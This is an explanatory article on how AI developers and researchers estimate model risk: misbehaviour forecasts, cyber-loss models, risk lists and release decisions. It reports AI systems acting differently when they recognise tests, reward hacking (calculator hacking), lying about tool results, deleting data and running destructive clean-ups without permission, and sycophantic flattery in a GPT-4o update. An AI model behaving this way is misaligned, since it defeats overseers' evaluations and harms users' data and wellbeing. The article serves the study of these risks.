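Tests can mismeasure misbehaviour if a model acts differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model lies in 2% of conversations that it doesn't recognise as tests and in 0.1% of those it does. A test that it always recognises would measure a rate of 0.1% and understate the problem 20-fold. A test could also overstate the problem if a model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game.

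OpenAI has written elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the simulation study, an AI monitor rated how far reasoning about oversight affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are only the monitor's judgements, and nobody checked what GPT-5.2 would have done in the same tests if it hadn't suspected it was being tested. The study therefore gives strong evidence that models can recognise the tests but doesn't show how wrong the resulting risk estimates are.

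The difficult prompts gave inaccurate forecasts, and the more likely causes are how OpenAI selected them and how it converted the results into rates. The model recognising that it was being tested probably doesn't explain the inaccuracy, because these prompts also come from real conversations.

### What the simulation cannot forecast

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million randomly sampled conversations will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten million. The catastrophes that developers worry about most may be at least that rare. OpenAI suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for this, but it hasn't tested the idea in this study.

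There is also little evidence on how well the audit finds new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but the researchers ran it afterwards, when they already knew about the fault. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. That result rules out new faults that occur in more than about three in 100,000 replies only if the audit notices every kind of fault that appears at least ten times in the sample.

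The method can also miss problems with new uses, because old conversations only show what people asked of the old model. If a new model can run a laboratory robot or manage a bank account, people will ask it to, and no earlier conversation will show how it behaves. The study covers a series of fairly similar models and warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. I think this is the most important limitation for release decisions, because the risk of a release often comes from new abilities.

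The results also depend on the automated grader, which labels replies both before and after the release. A forecast can therefore look perfect even if the grader misses half of all cases, as long as it misses the same half both times. For some faults, such as fabricating facts, the grader uses the model's written reasoning to judge what the model knew, and this method would fail if the model learned to hide its intentions.

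And as with benchmark failure rates, even a correct misbehaviour rate is not a probability of harm.

### Outside checks and later releases

All the authors work for OpenAI, which sells the models, and nobody outside the company can examine the private conversations. Registering the forecasts in advance makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results, but outsiders still have to trust the measurements. A brief search of a preprint server found no independent replication.

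*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two of the same authors, looks for a way to let outsiders use the method. It replaces the private data with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat picked the better of two OpenAI models about 64% of the time.

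Forecasts based on the public data had errors about 37 times as large for six faults as for the other categories. Most of the six involve tool use, such as lying about a tool's results, and the errors were probably larger because few people used chatbots for such work in 2023. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge, and acknowledge that the judge may have been "marking its own homework". Real rates were available only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how well the method works for other companies' models.

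OpenAI has kept using the simulation. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) published forecasts for that model but called the method "still experimental". Those forecasts should have been the next real test. However, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said that OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened.

In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July it forecast 8.6 for its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap must therefore come from changes in the measurements or the sample of conversations. OpenAI says it will prioritise checking its forecasts in future. Keeping the old grader and running it on the new model's conversations would help it do so.

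The July forecasts use a better comparison because OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same old conversations, so a flaw that affects both simulations equally should cancel out. The company predicted about the same amount of prohibited content overall, with sexual content up by 40% (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and poor responses on mental health down by roughly 40%. It used a lenient significance test and did not adjust for the number of categories, so one of these changes could easily be chance. The simulation also produced no calculator hacking, a prediction that especially needs checking against real use because an earlier forecast was off by a factor of 21.

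OpenAI has had partial success with coding agents, which are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Another AI model imitates the tools, using a copy of the original code and records of past results. In the first study, a judge comparing real and simulated work from GPT-5.5's test mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time; perfect imitation would give 50%.

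For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI says it found increases of similar size when it monitored its own employees' use. In one case the model ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines that the user had not named. But some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an unfinished version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on use of the older model. OpenAI gives no figures for how closely the forecast matched the monitoring results.

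By September OpenAI was applying the method to a much more capable model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned in an update that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

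## Turning cyber benchmark results into probabilities of harm

OpenAI's simulation forecasts how often a model will misbehave, but not how much damage would follow. For cybersecurity, the research organisation SaferAI has tried to convert benchmark scores into expected losses in dollars. Its method requires experts to write down each assumption behind an estimate, so others can see where they disagree. But human and simulated experts' estimates of the total loss have differed more than tenfold, and nobody has compared the estimates of AI's effect with actual losses.

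### An attack in six parts

In the scenario from SaferAI's 2025 pilot study, by Murray and colleagues, a criminal group breaks into a large company's systems to steal data or money. Its six components multiply together:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts by each × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of achieving the aims × damage per successful attack

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, that the three chances are 50%, 25% and 40%, and that a successful attack costs $2 million. On average, 5% of the 200 attempts succeed, so the expected loss from the ten successful attacks is $20 million a year.

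The experts estimated only the chance that the malware works, because this step depends heavily on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure. The researchers told them to assume that the criminals had full use of the model, with no safeguards.

The study described the model's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks in the style of cybersecurity competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the model could solve.

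### How the experts made their estimates

The study followed the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing other people's. The experts spent 15 minutes on each task: seven and a half reading about it and writing down a probability, five in a moderated discussion of everyone's figures, and two and a half making a second estimate. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the researchers averaged the second estimates instead of asking the experts to agree. Murray and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of discussion made answers more accurate.

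Answering alone first limits anchoring on colleagues' views, but the researchers told everyone that the criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI, so they all still started from the same number. That baseline was also an estimate, made by professional forecasters in another study, and the result depends on it. If AI adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, the expected loss rises by 40% from a baseline of 25% but doubles from a baseline of 10%.

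The researchers invited 20 experts to the panel and 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misreading what was asked, so the figures for the three hardest tasks come from only five people.

The wording also left many details unspecified. Participants asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. People who make different assumptions about these details will give different numbers even if they agree about AI. Participants also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt this nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

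### Two groups with different answers

Overall, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. But they had worked in two groups with separate discussions, and the groups ended up far apart. These are the averages of each group's published second estimates:

| Time the hardest task took the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
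|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are self-contained, while a real attack involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to get the best performance from a model.

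Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the fourth task, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after the other two had said 55% and 60%. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network. Both changes may have been sensible, but either expert might well have finished with a different number in the other group.

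The overall average hides this split. For the hardest task it is 58%, although nobody's final answer was between 38% and 70%.

A trial in which people attempt realistic work with and without AI would help more than adding competition tasks, which wouldn't settle the argument because the groups disagreed about what anyone can infer from them about real attacks. In biology, the laboratory trial found much less uplift than written tests had suggested. That is only a weak reason to take Group B's argument seriously, because creating malware is computer work, and a model can do much more of it directly than of laboratory work.

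### What multiplication does to small differences

If AI raises the chance that the malware works from 25% to 35% and the other components stay fixed, the expected loss rises by a factor of 1.4 (35/25). In the invented example, 14 attacks succeed each year instead of 10, and the loss rises from $20 million to $28 million. For a model that can solve the hardest task, Group B's average would multiply the loss by 1.5 and Group A's by 2.9.

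The other components probably wouldn't stay fixed. A model that helps with malware may also help criminals break into systems, make more attempts or do more damage, and it may attract new criminals. If it raised all six components by a factor of 1.4, the expected loss would be about 7.5 times as high (1.4^6). An assessment of only one step can therefore badly understate the total expected loss.

Disagreements grow in the same way. Suppose two experts differ by a factor of two on every component, which is roughly how far apart the groups were on the hardest task. If the same expert always gives the higher figure, their totals differ by a factor of 64 (2^6). If which expert is higher varies at random, some of the differences cancel out, and the totals typically differ by a factor of about five. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

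### The fuller method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to every component. Analysts choose a set of representative attacks and break each one into parts. They estimate the yearly loss without AI, mostly from past incidents, and pick a benchmark for each part. Experts then estimate how each part would change as models solve harder tasks, and a computer combines their estimates.

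The new version fixes some of the pilot's problems. A model counts as able to solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Experts have weeks instead of minutes, and skilled forecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. For each figure, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

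To combine the answers, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each component from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible losses. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who gives high figures for one component may give high figures for the rest. If each round mixed different experts' answers, high and low figures would partly cancel out and the experts would seem to disagree less than they do.

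Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewing their baseline figures would notice mistakes. They sent him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right. But a company could easily run the same check when its staff review a risk assessment.

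### Nine scenarios and a tenfold gap

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur email scams to espionage by states. One scenario covers ransomware, with which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. For attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the estimated loss without AI is simple enough to work out by hand:

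10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers compared part of this estimate with real payments. The estimate implies that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned as much per person, the total would be around $600 million. Reported ransom payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024, which suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size. However, ransoms make up only about a fifth of the estimated damage (the rest is recovery costs), and the comparison doesn't test anything about AI.

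To estimate AI's effect, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this one scenario, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare it with human experts. The two panels' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated panel's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together gave a much larger increase in total risk for the human experts than for the simulated panel, in some cases more than ten times as large.

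The human average also depended on a few very high values, and more than three-quarters of the results were below it. A release committee that saw only the expected loss wouldn't know this. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer however capable the model was.

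In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates suggested that the best models available in late 2025 raised the risk. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. Part of the fall therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty, and a company shouldn't read it as evidence of safety.

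Converting benchmark results into inputs required rough approximations. The team used a second benchmark, BountyBench, based on real software flaws. The best system they knew of had solved five of its 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

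For some components, neither benchmark was a good fit. Murray and colleagues linked ransom size to Cybench, for example, while acknowledging that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think the method can already help show which risks deserve attention first.

### Replacing the experts with language models

Human experts can take up to a month of part-time work on one scenario, so a reliable simulated panel would be very useful. The 2026 study *Scalable Delphi*, which shares an author with SaferAI's paper on the nine scenarios, tested such panels on questions with known answers. The researchers showed the panel how other AI agents had done on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to estimate one agent's hidden result.

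Across three benchmarks, estimates from panels of either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels' estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the estimates depended mainly on prior information about particular AI models.

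These are good predictions, but the task was much easier than predicting harm. The panel could see how similar agents had done on the same test, whereas nobody has a list of the losses that criminals caused with each earlier model. The largest error on one benchmark was for an agent that did better than every agent the panel had seen, and a developer about to release its strongest model must usually make the same kind of prediction. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were also often too narrow, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

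The researchers also gave their panels the questions from SaferAI's pilot. GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. This doesn't show that Group A was right, because Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group, and in SaferAI's earlier tests the simulated experts had been closer to the humans who gave low estimates. The choice of language model can therefore change the estimates, as the choice of experts can.

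Giving one model several roles doesn't make up for this. On the ransomware questions, the same model's answers in different roles differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 points after the roles had seen a summary of the panel's views. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points at that stage. A simulated panel may therefore agree mainly because all its members are the same model.

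Simulated panels make it easier to find and fix mistakes in the questions. In the ransomware study, the background information gave both the chance that a victim pays (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about the payment. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. They then reworded the question and asked it again, which would have been much harder with a human panel. After the change, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

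### Better arguments, unproven accuracy

The best argument for this kind of structure is that critics can find the exact figure they dispute. Two members of a release committee might both say that a model would give criminals "meaningful help" when one means 38% and the other means 72%. The pilot showed that difference and the reason for it.

It is less clear that the structure makes estimates more accurate. None of these studies reports an unaided estimate of the total loss from the same experts to compare with the calculated total. Breaking an attack into parts can also introduce errors. Murray and colleagues point out that very narrow questions may lead experts to picture particular routes to success and miss others that an overall judgement would have included. Formulas have a good record in medicine and psychology, where they were tested on cases with known outcomes, but there are no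 such cases for testing these estimates.

The estimates assume that criminals can use everything the model is capable of, and they leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response. Both choices raise the estimated risk. However, the method may underestimate rare but enormous losses. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. This would be especially useful to developers, who have more control over their safeguards than over the number of criminals.

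Checking the totals against real losses will be difficult because losses vary widely from year to year. In one survey the researchers used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. Changes of that size would hide a 1.4-fold effect of AI, although a tenfold effect would be hard to miss. One of SaferAI's models predicts substantially more ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see whether that happens. But AI and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability. SaferAI also hopes to register predictions before trials of AI's uplift in cybersecurity, which would be a cleaner test.

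Analysts will have to update any such test as models improve. Scores on Cybench rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 55–60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, and in September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The pilot's estimate of 30–35% therefore applies to models that are long out of date. Its estimates for more capable models are now more relevant, but the experts disagreed most about those. Once models saturate a benchmark, analysts will need a harder test and a new round of expert estimates.

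## The risks developers list and the harms that are reported

SaferAI's loss estimates cover only the nine kinds of attack that its researchers chose to study. Even if those estimates are accurate, the total leaves out any kind of attack that nobody thought of. Every way of judging risk has this problem, because people can't give a probability to a harm they haven't thought of.

Suppose a team lists five independent risks of a release and correctly gives each a 1% chance. It will estimate about a 4.9% chance that at least one happens. If it has missed a sixth independent risk with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the six happens is about 9.7%, roughly twice the team's estimate. Checking the calibration of the five estimates would not reveal this mistake, so the completeness of a risk list needs its own test.

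### What developers write about their models

Most people who share AI models write down few risks or none. Companies and individuals publish models on the website Hugging Face, often with a description called a model card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, but in 52,983 of these the writer had left the template's request for details in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named any risks.

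Many of those cards were copies, so the researchers kept one version of each risk section. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract every risk as a short phrase, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". Software and then people removed the repeats, which left 2,863 distinct risks. On a sample of 50 cards, GPT-4o's extractions matched those of human annotators 90% of the time.

The researchers then compared developers' concerns with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 frameworks, most of them academic. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports and held 869 incidents at the time. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. For this comparison, the researchers went back to all 37,401 mentions of a risk on the cards, including copies:

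| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

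Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, which account for about half of the incidents, so the concern is reasonable. The largest gap is in malicious use, and most of it comes from fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These three made up 14.7% of incidents but 2.4% of developers' mentions and 4.6% of researchers' risks. In one incident, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

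Developers mentioned fraud 912 times, so even if no card mentioned it twice, more than 90% of the cards that named any risks left it out. Fraud's small share of mentions wouldn't prove this by itself, because if every card listed fraud once alongside 40 technical faults, fraud would still make up only 2.4% of mentions. Some of the omissions were surely reasonable, since a model that finds tumours in scans is of little use for committing fraud.

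Copying makes the shares harder to interpret. Each distinct risk was mentioned about 13 times on average, so a few widely copied texts can largely determine how common a category looks. A developer who pastes in the risk section from an older model's card may not have thought about any of the risks in it. Rao and colleagues suspect that such reuse also explains why the proportion of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024.

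A listed risk may still be too vague to help. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes". The developer of one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces", leaving readers to work out that this makes deepfake scams possible.

### What developers who use other people's models worry about

A model's developer often can't know what other people will do with it. A downstream developer who builds a hiring tool or a medical chatbot on top of it should be better placed to foresee the harm. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 downstream developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86 people recruited online. They also sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of failure, allowing more than one type per incident.

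| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Average importance in survey (1–5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
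| Model leaking private data | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Data used to train the original model | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |

Only five interviewees raised malicious use, although it played a part in 28% of incidents. When survey respondents rated a list of concerns that the researchers supplied, they scored malicious use higher than bias or unreliability, and 87% called it very or extremely important. The interviews and the survey used different samples, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developers often don't think of misuse until someone mentions it, rather than thinking of it and judging it unlikely.

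The survey is a poor guide to which safety concerns developers would rank first. All eight average scores fell between 4.21 and 4.56, and few people will tell a researcher that a safety concern doesn't matter.

Respondents rated their practices on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). Ensuring data quality (3.25) and following security practices (3.24) scored highest. Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest (2.86), although feedback is one of the few ways to learn about a harm that nobody listed. Respondents also tested less for misuse (2.94) than for bad behaviour by the model itself (3.22).

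In the interviews, 14 of the 18 developers described testing their models for safety, but only three described working out who would use the software and what might be sensitive for them. The tests varied in quality. One developer picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe, while others combined automatic measures with human review.

Eight interviewees relied on their model suppliers to have followed good safety practice. Those suppliers don't always write down what they did, and poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the survey's most strongly felt difficulties. People may therefore use a model without knowing its weaknesses, and its supplier may not know how they will use it. Both can easily miss harms that arise only when a particular use exposes a weakness.

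### Why incidents are a poor answer key

Both studies used the same database, so they don't independently confirm each other. The results also depend heavily on how researchers sort the incidents. Rao and colleagues put each incident in one category and classed 24% as system failures. Gao and colleagues, with different categories and several labels per incident, found unreliable models in 50%.

News coverage also shapes the database, and a deepfake of a politician is probably more likely to be reported than a thousand wrong answers to tax questions. Some harms are hard for anyone outside a company to see. Gao and colleagues linked only four incidents to the original model's training data, but a person who gets a biased answer can't know what data the model learned from. Social, economic and environmental harms develop slowly and are difficult to trace to a particular system, which may be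 why they make up 18% of researchers' risks but less than 4% of incidents.

The database is least useful for judging the disasters that the largest developers concentrate on. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for eight of the 869 incidents, or 0.9%, compared with 5% of the risks that researchers identify. The database can't include catastrophes that haven't happened, and a simple count gives a $500 theft as much weight as a thousand deaths, so this more than fivefold difference doesn't show that researchers worry too much about these dangers.

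The comparison is also difficult because the developers mostly didn't build the systems involved in the incidents. Many incidents involve products such as self-driving cars or Google's image search, while many of the cards describe language models that individuals have adapted. Gao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their interviewees didn't necessarily build any of the systems that failed. A fair test would compare each system's risk list with the harms that people later traced to that system, but neither study does this.

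A developer can leave a risk off a public page without thinking it improbable. An author may have left out fraud because she never thought of it, considered it too obvious to mention, or didn't want to advertise it. A company may have assessed it in internal documents, which Rao and colleagues couldn't include. Their results are therefore good evidence that public model descriptions rarely warn of misuse, but much weaker evidence that developers underestimate how often misuse happens.

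### RiskRAG and the choice between two models

*RiskRAG* is a tool that could remind people of risks they might forget. It takes a description of a model, finds similar models and related past incidents, and uses GPT-4o to turn the risks recorded for them into a report. It then ranks the risks, putting those that affect more of the model's likely uses first and giving extra priority to those that have already caused harm. This rule is consistent, but it also favors risks that the news media choose to cover.

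Its makers measured one kind of completeness. They gave the tool only the descriptions of popular models and compared the risks it produced with those the developers had written:

recall = developers' risks that the tool also found / all the developers' risks

precision = tool's risks that the developers also listed / all the tool's risks

When the tool drew on ten similar models, it found 75% of the risks that developers had listed (its recall), but only 20% of the risks it produced were on the developers' lists (its precision). The low precision may not be a fault, because the tool's makers reviewed its results for ten of the most downloaded models and thought most of the extra risks were relevant ones the developers had left out. The high recall is also weak evidence that the tool works well, since it measures agreement with the lists the tool was supposed to improve on. If every developer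 had left out fraud, a tool that also omitted it would not have scored any lower.

RiskRAG's makers then ran two experiments with users. In the first, 50 AI developers wrote to a manager asking for permission to use a model in hiring. Each saw the risk section of an ordinary model card and a RiskRAG report, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report. They rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the model card.

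The second experiment was closer to a release decision. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose between two similar models for a job such as writing subtitles for broadcasts. They then read about a past incident, saw risk information on both models, and could change their choice. Each participant did this twice, once with ordinary model cards and once with RiskRAG reports.

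Three of the researchers graded the participants' written explanations. With RiskRAG, developers and designers named more risks and argued better for their choice, and developers also named more ways of reducing the risks. The media professionals' improvement was not statistically significant. These results show that people read and used the reports, but not that they judged the risks better, because a report that lists more risks gives readers more to repeat.

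After reading a RiskRAG report, 82% of the developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading the ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. Everyone also read about an incident both times, and that may have caused much of the rethinking. Developers became less confident in their choice after reading, but not significantly more so with RiskRAG.

The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer. That was a sensible way to study how people weigh risks, but it ruled out any test of accuracy, so nobody can tell whether the new choices were better.

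### Brainstorming with and without AI

Companies often assess risks in teams. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether AI helps a team think of more risks. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in total. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion, and four discussed a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, further ideas, related incidents or help sorting their ideas.

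For each idea, five people who worked in law or AI engineering then rated qualities such as how plausible it was. For risks, they also rated likelihood and severity:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Rated likelihood of risks (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
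| Rated severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |

The teams that used AI to discuss the chatbot had 48% more ideas, but only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, the published counts show 41% more ideas (the paper's text gives 22%) and only four more risks. Most of the extra ideas were benefits or ways to reduce risks, which are useful but don't help a team notice a danger it has overlooked.

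The raters considered the chatbot risks more likely and more severe when the team had used AI, but found no significant difference for the kidney system. These ratings are opinions, and a vivid risk can seem likely to five raters but never happen. The researchers had no outcomes to check the ratings against.

The comparison also included only three teams per side for the chatbot and two per side for the kidney system, and one unusually thoughtful team could produce differences of this size. Ideas from the same team aren't independent, so the reported statistical significance is weaker evidence than it seems.

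The tool may not fill the most important gap either. Its own suggestions were mainly about what the AI system could or couldn't do, which is close to what developers already list most. People came up with more of the risks that spread through society or build up over time. Participants did like being able to look up real incidents, including romance fraud with relationship chatbots. Looking up past cases may be a better way to remind developers about fraud than asking a model for new ideas, though the study didn't test the two separately.

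Using AI made people more confident about assessing risks (3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for those who didn't use it) and less anxious (1.77, compared with 2.47). They were also more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, even though their teams had listed more risks. One participant said that when time was short, people became "less critical of what the tool said". RiskRAG's users, by contrast, became less confident after reading about the risks. Neither change can be counted as an improvement without data on outcomes, and a release committee should be wary of a procedure that mainly makes a team comfortable.

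### Scoring a list against later harm

In a small trial of RiskLens, the tool that matches a new product with past incidents, users seemed to consider more kinds of risk. But as with RiskRAG and the workshops, nobody measured whether the users or the tool had correctly predicted harm.

Researchers could test whether a tool helps developers foresee harms by asking teams to list the risks of a product about to be released, with and without the tool, and sealing the lists. Two years later, they could count how many of the harms traced to the product appeared on each list. The test would be slow but fairly cheap, and it would also work for the impact questionnaires that some governments require.

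The scoring would need to penalize long lists, because a team could avoid missing any harm by listing every risk it could imagine. Asking for a probability for each risk would provide that penalty, since the Brier score penalizes high probabilities for harms that never happen. The probabilities would also help show whether a team forgot a risk or misjudged it. Prompting teams to list more risks would help one that forgot fraud, but it wouldn't correct a problem such as optimism or anchoring in a team that put fraud at 0.1% when the real chance was 10%.

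## Release decisions that rested on test scores

A company can leave a harm out of its tests, just as a team can leave one off its list of risks, and good results may then reassure the people who approve a release. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after mostly good test results and withdrew it within days. xAI set numerical limits for releasing its models and later dropped them. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results.

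A decision based on a score can go wrong in three ways. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice:

- The score may be wrong. If the grader marks many dangerous answers as safe, a failure rate of 5% might come out as 1%.
- The score may be for the wrong thing. The chatbot may really get 95% of medical exam questions right, but patients don't ask exam questions.
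- Someone may overrule the score. The test correctly shows that the advice is dangerous, and an executive releases the chatbot anyway.

A company can fix inaccurate scores by using a better grader, but if the test measures the wrong thing, the company needs a different test. If executives keep overruling the results of good tests, the company needs to change who can approve a release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

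OpenAI rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so even a rare bad effect could have reached many of them.

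OpenAI had four main ways of checking an update like this:

- Staff ran the model on fixed sets of prompts that covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests looked mostly at harm that malicious users could do, and a bad result could block the launch.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences and how they used it.
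- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model and judged whether it behaved well. OpenAI informally called these "vibe checks".

The results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, a risk OpenAI had discussed for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of its approval process.

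OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers felt uneasy. It launched the update, mainly because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

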